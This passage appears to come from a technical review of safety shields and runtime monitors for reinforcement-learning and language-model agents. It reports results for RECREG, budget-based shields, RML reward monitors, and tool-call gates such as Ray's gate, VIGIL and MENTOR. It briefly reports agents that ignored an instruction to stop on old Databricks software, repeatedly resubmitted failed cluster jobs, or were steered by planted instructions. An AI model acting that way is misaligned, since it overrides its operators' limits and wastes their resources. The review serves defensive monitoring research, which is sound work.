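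In Mini Pacman, the agent's performance depended heavily on knowing the dynamics. With exact transition probabilities, the agent nearly always collected the food, and it touched the ghost in 0.3 per cent of episodes. With estimated probabilities, it was fairly safe but hardly ever got the food. Without a model, it touched the ghost in about one episode in ten, no better than PPO-Lagrangian. The rule needs only a two-state automaton, so the difficulty lies in estimating the risk across more than 8,000 states.

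On an easier task, the smaller bomb grid with the "stay one more step" rule, a well-chosen fixed penalty was as safe as model-free RECREG (0.996 for both) and earned slightly more reward. Goodall and Belardinelli call Recovery RL the closest existing method and included it in the comparison, but left it out of their numerical tables.

Checking the risk at every step also takes time. In Mini Pacman, the exact and model-free modes ran at about 2,600 steps per second. Model-based mode ran at 250 steps per second when it calculated the risk and 27 when it estimated the risk from 10,000 simulated futures.

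### Seaquest and Safety Gym with a learned world model

A table doesn't work when the agent's input is an image. For these tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment from images and trains on sequences simulated by that model. Before each action, the program simulates 512 futures of 30 or 50 steps, each starting with the proposed action and continuing with the backup policy. If more than 1 per cent of them contain a violation, the backup policy takes over.

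In this version, the automaton only marks the steps at which a violation occurs. Neither policy receives the automaton state, so the world model's memory has to learn the rest of the rule from those marks. The paper doesn't test whether giving the policies that state would work better, although Yalcinkaya's cooperative agents did better with updated automata than with a learned memory.

In Seaquest, rule 1 requires the submarine to surface only with a diver on board, never run out of oxygen, and never be hit. Rule 2 requires it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Violations in the table are per 10,000 steps, and the ± figures are standard errors over five seeds. AMBS is an earlier shield by the same authors that also uses imagined futures.

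| Agent | Rule 1: score | Rule 1: violations | Rule 2: score | Rule 2: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no rule | 2,440 ± 400 | 5.3 ± 0.7 | 2,440 ± 400 | 17.9 ± 5.8 |
| DreamerV3, Lagrangian penalty | 706 ± 162 | 9.8 ± 1.4 | 580 ± 54 | 1.9 ± 0.9 |
| AMBS | 2,350 ± 340 | 4.2 ± 0.2 | 2,480 ± 483 | 2.0 ± 0.8 |
| RECREG | 3,140 ± 326 | 4.4 ± 0.2 | 2,700 ± 364 | 2.5 ± 0.7 |

Under rule 2, RECREG cut violations by a factor of seven without lowering the score. Rule 1 leaves less room for improvement because a good player mostly follows it anyway. Under both rules, the penalised agent lost more than two thirds of its score and RECREG scored highest, but RECREG's lead over AMBS is within the noise for rule 2, and AMBS committed slightly fewer violations.

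In Safety Gym, where the agents received camera images, RECREG reduced contact with hazards by factors of 9 to 23 compared with unconstrained DreamerV3. It also earned about a fifth less reward in the easiest of the three tasks and less than half as much in the others. The rules in these tasks concern single moments, so the results don't test the automaton's memory.

The theorem guarantees nothing in these experiments. A Seaquest episode can last 27,000 steps, over which a fixed allowance of 1 per cent per step adds up to 27,000 per cent.

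### Guarantees with uncertain probabilities

In model-based mode, RECREG's shield uses a single estimate of each probability, whereas Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use recorded transitions to calculate an interval that contains each true probability with high confidence. Their shield uses the worst values within these intervals. If every interval contains the true probability, every policy that the shield permits stays within the risk limit.

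The monitor stores the automaton state and the remaining violation budget. When choosing an action, the agent also assigns a budget to each possible next state. Each budget must be at least as large as the unavoidable risk in that state, and the expected budget must not exceed the agent's current budget.

Suppose the agent has a risk budget of 1 per cent left, and an action leads to state A with probability 0.9 and to state B with probability 0.1. The agent can assign a budget of 0.5 per cent to A and 5.5 per cent to B, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1. If the data show only that the probability of B is between 5 and 15 per cent, the shield uses 15 per cent. The same assignment then requires a budget of 1.25 per cent, so the agent has to lower the budget for A or B or choose another action.

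As with supervisors built from recorded data, no number of samples can rule out a rare event. If a transition has not occurred in 1,000 attempts, the 95 per cent interval for its probability extends to 0.37 per cent. After 20,000 attempts without an occurrence, it extends to 0.02 per cent. The designer therefore has to know which transitions are possible, or assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists.

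Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in versions of Media Streaming, the bomb grid and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for every state and action. In one Pacman variant, too few samples made the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the target. Where a shield existed, the agents met the target, and their rewards approached those of agents with a known model as the number of samples grew. Agents with shields based on single estimates earned high rewards but often missed the target with small and medium samples.

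Each safety measurement came from only 15 episodes. An agent that breaks the rule in 5 per cent of episodes has a 46 per cent chance of completing 15 without a violation, so the proof is better evidence of safety here than the measurements.

The samples came from a simulator, where violations do no harm. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that learns such intervals while the agent explores.

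### What a safe shield has to forbid

Classical shields prevent every violation and permit every policy that is certain to avoid violations. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield of the usual kind can do both once some risk is allowed.

In one example, chance sends the agent to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and a bad action that certainly leads to a violation. The probability of a violation must not exceed 50 per cent, so a policy is acceptable if it takes the bad action in at most one room. When the agent chooses the bad action in the left room, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the right one. Blocking the action would interfere with a policy that takes it only in the left room, but permitting it in both rooms would fail to stop a policy that takes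 it in both.

RECREG blocks the bad action in both rooms because its risk there is 100 per cent. This is safe but stricter than necessary. The shield with violation budgets avoids the dilemma by having the agent commit to a budget for each room before entering one. The agent can, for example, assign 100 per cent to the left room and zero to the right. This commitment allows Hamel-De le Court and colleagues to prove that, under certain conditions, their shield rules out no safe policy.

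Some widely used shields block any action that is much riskier than the safest one available. Heck and colleagues show that these shields don't guarantee any limit on overall risk, because many small risks can add up. The fixed 1 per cent threshold in the Seaquest experiments has the same weakness.

The paper's own method starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and adds permissions from recorded behaviour, one at a time. After each addition, the program recalculates the worst risk that any permitted policy could run and withdraws the permission if that risk exceeds the limit. In the example, the program permits the bad action in whichever room comes up first in the records and keeps blocking the one in the other room. The program may add permissions only between episodes. If it added them during an episode, it could permit the bad action in whichever room the agent entered.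 Each resulting shield would be safe on its own, but the agent would break the rule every time.

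## Rules that need more than finite memory: counting and tool calls

An automaton only has to count to four to forbid four identical moves in a row. Other rules put no limit on how high it must count. For example, a rule might let an agent move left any number of times but require that its right moves never outnumber its left moves.

No finite automaton can monitor this rule. An automaton with n states can receive n + 1 different inputs made up of 0 to n left moves. Because there are more inputs than states, two of these inputs, i lefts and j lefts with i smaller than j, must leave it in the same state. If j right moves follow, the agent that made i lefts breaks the rule and the agent that made j lefts doesn't, but the automaton gives the same output for both. Adding states only moves this error to larger counts.

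A rule that the two totals must be equal also needs more than finite memory, for the same reason. It isn't a safety property either, because an agent with a surplus of left moves can still even out the totals later, so a monitor can judge the rule only at the end of an episode.

If an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, 1,002 states are enough for the first rule: one for each surplus of left moves from 0 to 1,000, plus a violating state. In practice, then, the problem is often the automaton's size, especially when the rule is "never repeat any earlier request", because the automaton has to store the set of requests already made. Twenty possible requests give 2²⁰ sets, which require more than a million states. If a request can contain any text or number, there are infinitely many possible requests. A translation function with finitely many tokens must then give some different requests the same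 token, so the automaton can't distinguish a repeat of one from a first use of another.

### Reward monitors that count

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces the finite automaton that specifies a reward with a monitor that can store numbers. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) describes permitted sequences of events, much like a regular expression, but with variables and conditions. The monitor's state is the part of the description that later events must still match. For example, if the task is to observe A any number of times and then B the same number of times, the state after three As is "another A, or three Bs", and after the first B it becomes "two more Bs".

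At each step, the program does the following:

1. It compares the environment state and action with the designer's event patterns and stores any values they carry, such as a distance.
2. It rewrites the description to leave only what remains.
3. It gives one of four verdicts: the sequence satisfies the description whatever happens next, satisfies it for now, doesn't satisfy it yet, or can no longer satisfy it.
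4. It calculates the reward from the verdict and the new monitor state.
5. It gives the agent the reward, the environment state and the monitor state.

This is state augmentation with a monitor that may have infinitely many states.

The experiments use Q-learning on a small grid of letters. In the main task, the agent visits A and receives a number N, then has to visit B, C and D in that order, with N visits to D. The agent gets 100 points for success and loses 40 for visiting a letter out of order. It also gets 10 points whenever the monitor state changes and 2 for each new combination of monitor and environment state.

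Donnelly and colleagues compared this agent with two that used counting reward automata, an earlier design that has counters but requires the designer to list every possible observation. For N up to 3, the RML agent learned faster than the counting agent that used ordinary Q-learning, but slower than the one that replays each step from other machine states. For N from 4 to 10, only the RML agent learned the task.

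The other agents failed because the researchers had listed only observations 1 to 3 for them, a limit they call arbitrary. Because N never exceeded 10, an ordinary automaton with 33 states could have encoded the whole task. The experiment therefore shows that variables save the designer work, but it doesn't test a task that finite automata can't encode.

In another example, the agent must go to C if it has observed A fewer than three times, and to D otherwise. RML needs one comparison for this, whatever the threshold, while a reward machine needs a separate state for each count below it. But the printed RML formula reverses the two branches, so the agent goes to C after three or more As.

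A second experiment tested whether the agent needs the monitor state. With N fixed at 1, agents that received the state learned to succeed every time within 1,000 episodes, even without the bonus for monitor changes. Agents trained with RMLGym, an earlier system that returns only rewards, didn't learn the task reliably. This supports giving the agent the state, although the two groups also had different learning settings. The RMLGym agents started by choosing 75 per cent of their actions at random, and this share was repeatedly multiplied by 0.999. If this happened once per episode, they still chose about 28 per cent of their actions at random at the end, when the other agents chose almost none that way. These settings were the best found for RMLGym in a search.

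Q-learning also loses its guarantee of finding the correct values when the number of monitor states is unlimited, because the agent can't try every action in every state. There is always a higher count that it hasn't reached. A neural network could take the count as a numeric input and generalise to higher counts, but Donnelly and colleagues note that this wouldn't restore the guarantee. Their experiments avoid the problem by keeping the number of monitor states finite.

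### What a monitor can enforce by blocking

Language-model agents that call software tools to send email, edit files or move money normally have an unlimited number of possible calls, because each call has a tool name and arguments that can be any text or amount. A rule might forbid opening a customer's order before identifying the customer, or repeatedly submitting the same failed job.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a violation. Such a monitor must evaluate each run without reference to the program's other possible runs. It can't allow a bad beginning that later steps might correct, because the program may stop before taking them. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Schneider shows that only safety properties meet all three conditions.

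One of Schneider's examples is a seller who has taken a customer's payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

Monitors that work by halting the program can't enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but a monitor can't enforce it because time keeps passing after the program halts. It can enforce a limit of ten program steps instead. Schneider's monitors can have infinitely many states, though he expected real security rules to need only modest storage.

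Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to tool calls. A *gate* receives each proposed call before it takes effect and allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. Ray requires two things of a gate:

- It is *sound* if the calls that go through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes.
- It is *transparent* if it never changes anything in a sequence that obeys the rule.

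A gate that blocks everything is sound, so without transparency the question would be trivial.

The gates in Ray's main theorem are *register automata*. These have finitely many control states, a fixed number of registers that store data such as a user's name, and counters, including a separate counter for each recipient or other key. By the theorem, such a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently exactly when the rule is a safety property and a register automaton can recognise the sequences that don't yet break it. (The rule must permit at least one infinite sequence.) To enforce "identify the customer before opening an order", the gate stores the identified customer in a register and blocks any order request from someone else.

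One half of the proof builds an action filter from the automaton. For the other half, suppose the rule isn't a safety property. Then there is a forbidden infinite sequence whose every finite beginning can be continued into a permitted sequence. To be transparent, the gate must allow each call, since the agent may be following a permitted sequence. The gate therefore lets the whole forbidden sequence through, so it isn't sound.

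"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is such a rule. A monitor that could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived would enforce it, but a gate has to allow or block the payment immediately and can't undo it.

The theorem assumes that the gate has correct answers to any yes-or-no questions in the rule. A spending limit meets this assumption, but a ban on emailing personal data generally doesn't, because a person or program has to judge whether a text contains any.

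### Checking the rules themselves

Designers would also like to know whether a set of rules can ever be broken, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can decide this in general if the rules may use two counters that can be incremented, decremented and tested for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, and Ray's construction makes the violating state reachable exactly when the simulated program halts, which no algorithm can decide for every program. The gate can still enforce these rules call by call.

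The question becomes decidable for a more limited class of rules, which use counters that only go up and compare them only with fixed numbers, not with each other. For example, suppose the agent may send each recipient at most 100 dollars, in whole dollars. All totals above 100 are equivalent, so a checking program needs only 102 values, the totals from 0 to 100 and "over". It also needs to follow only one recipient, because payments to one don't affect the limit for another. Ray shows that the check needs memory polynomial in the size of the rules, though it may take a very long time.

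The ban on repeating an earlier request belongs to this class because each request is a key with its own counter and a limit of 1. The rule about left and right moves is outside the class because it compares two totals. The gate keeps an entry for every recipient or request so far, so its memory still grows as it runs.

Ray's experiments concern rules that need a fallible judge, so they don't test these theorems. In 949 test episodes, a gate that used a small language model as its judge cut successful attacks by planted instructions from 45 to 4. It also blocked 78 per cent of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. In a paired rerun of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. Ray takes those 5 as proof that blocking changes what the agent proposes next, although two runs of a language model can also differ by chance. If Ray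 is right, recordings of an agent without a gate can't show how it will behave with one.

### VIGIL

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that use *skills*, which are packages of tools with written instructions. In one recorded run, an agent analysing dashcam video for a self-driving system estimated the camera's own motion and used the estimate to pick out moving objects. No single call was wrong, but the rules required a check of the estimate before the next step used it, and the agent checked only the final output.

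VIGIL keeps the whole run instead of a summary state, recording each call's action, named arguments, success or failure, and part of its output. A language model translates the written instructions into rules such as "a call that uses x must come after a call that validated x", where x can be any value but must be the same in both places. A solver, a program that checks whether logical statements can all be true together, tests the rules against the recorded facts. If they conflict, VIGIL blocks the pending call and reports which call is at fault. Some rules, like the payment rule, require a later step, and VIGIL checks those only when the run ends, too late to prevent a violation.

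Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec, which applies its rules to one proposed call at a time; Progent, which uses lists of permitted calls; and a language model that judged the whole run.

| Monitor | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
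| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The selection of runs favored VIGIL, because the researchers counted a run as a violation only if they could identify the responsible calls from the record. In two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL's lead over the next best system shrank to 0.1 and 0.3 points out of 100 on a combined score for missed violations and false alarms. Memory of earlier calls therefore seems to matter mainly for rules that refer to them.

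VIGIL's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 89.6 per cent. That figure depends on nearly half of the runs being violations. If only 5 per cent were violations, about two in three alarms would be false at the same error rates. One false alarm came from a rule about *bulk* changes to a calendar. The translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment, even though the solver's answer was correct for the translated rule.

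The researchers also ran agents 216 times with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, of which the researchers confirmed 34. In one run, the agent carried on with Databricks commands although its instructions were to stop if the software was older than a certain version. In another, an agent using NVIDIA's skills kept resubmitting jobs to a computing cluster after failed evaluations. NVIDIA acknowledged that this was a real cost concern.

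The resubmissions are the tool-call counterpart of dithering, but NVIDIA's instructions include no limit on retries. Someone has to choose a limit before a gate can enforce it. If the limit is three submissions per job, for example, the rule needs only one small counter for each job.

These runs used stand-ins that logged external commands without carrying them out. The results show which calls VIGIL would have blocked, but not what the agents would have done next.

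### Whether the model receives the monitor's state

Of these monitors, only the RML reward monitors give their state to the agent during training. Ray's gates and VIGIL work with already trained language models, and neither gives the model the monitor's state as a regular input. When VIGIL blocks a call, it returns the reason, which the operator can let the agent use to replan.

Two related systems give the model more feedback, but they don't train it on the monitor's state either. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) check each tool call against rules about order while the model is still writing it. If the call would break a rule, the program makes the model try again and lowers the probability of the same mistake. In tests on customer service for a shop and an airline, every agent followed the formal rules all the time, as the design intends.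 Without the system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them 77.4 per cent of the time. With it, the model also completed more tasks, 75.2 per cent compared with 71.8.

In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) report that agents often keep repeating a blocked call unless told what to do instead, so their program adds advice. For example, if an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the program blocks the booking, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check. After a permitted call, the program lists the duties still open. This gives the model part of the monitor's state as text. The program can also change the model's output probabilities directly, ruling out forbidden tools and favouring those that advance the task.

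MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is open, up to a maximum number of calls. This can't force the agent to make a booking, but it stops the agent from giving up early.

Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent completed the same task correctly five times out of five. In one set of 47 tasks, the model Gemma 4 did so for 51 per cent without a monitor, 62 per cent with AgentSpec and 72 per cent with MENTOR's written advice. Each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so the gap between the two monitors could be chance. MENTOR's advantage over no monitor is clearer in a set of 51 banking tasks, where the small model Llama 3.1 never succeeded five times in a row on its own but did so for 76 per cent of the tasks with MENTOR's advice.
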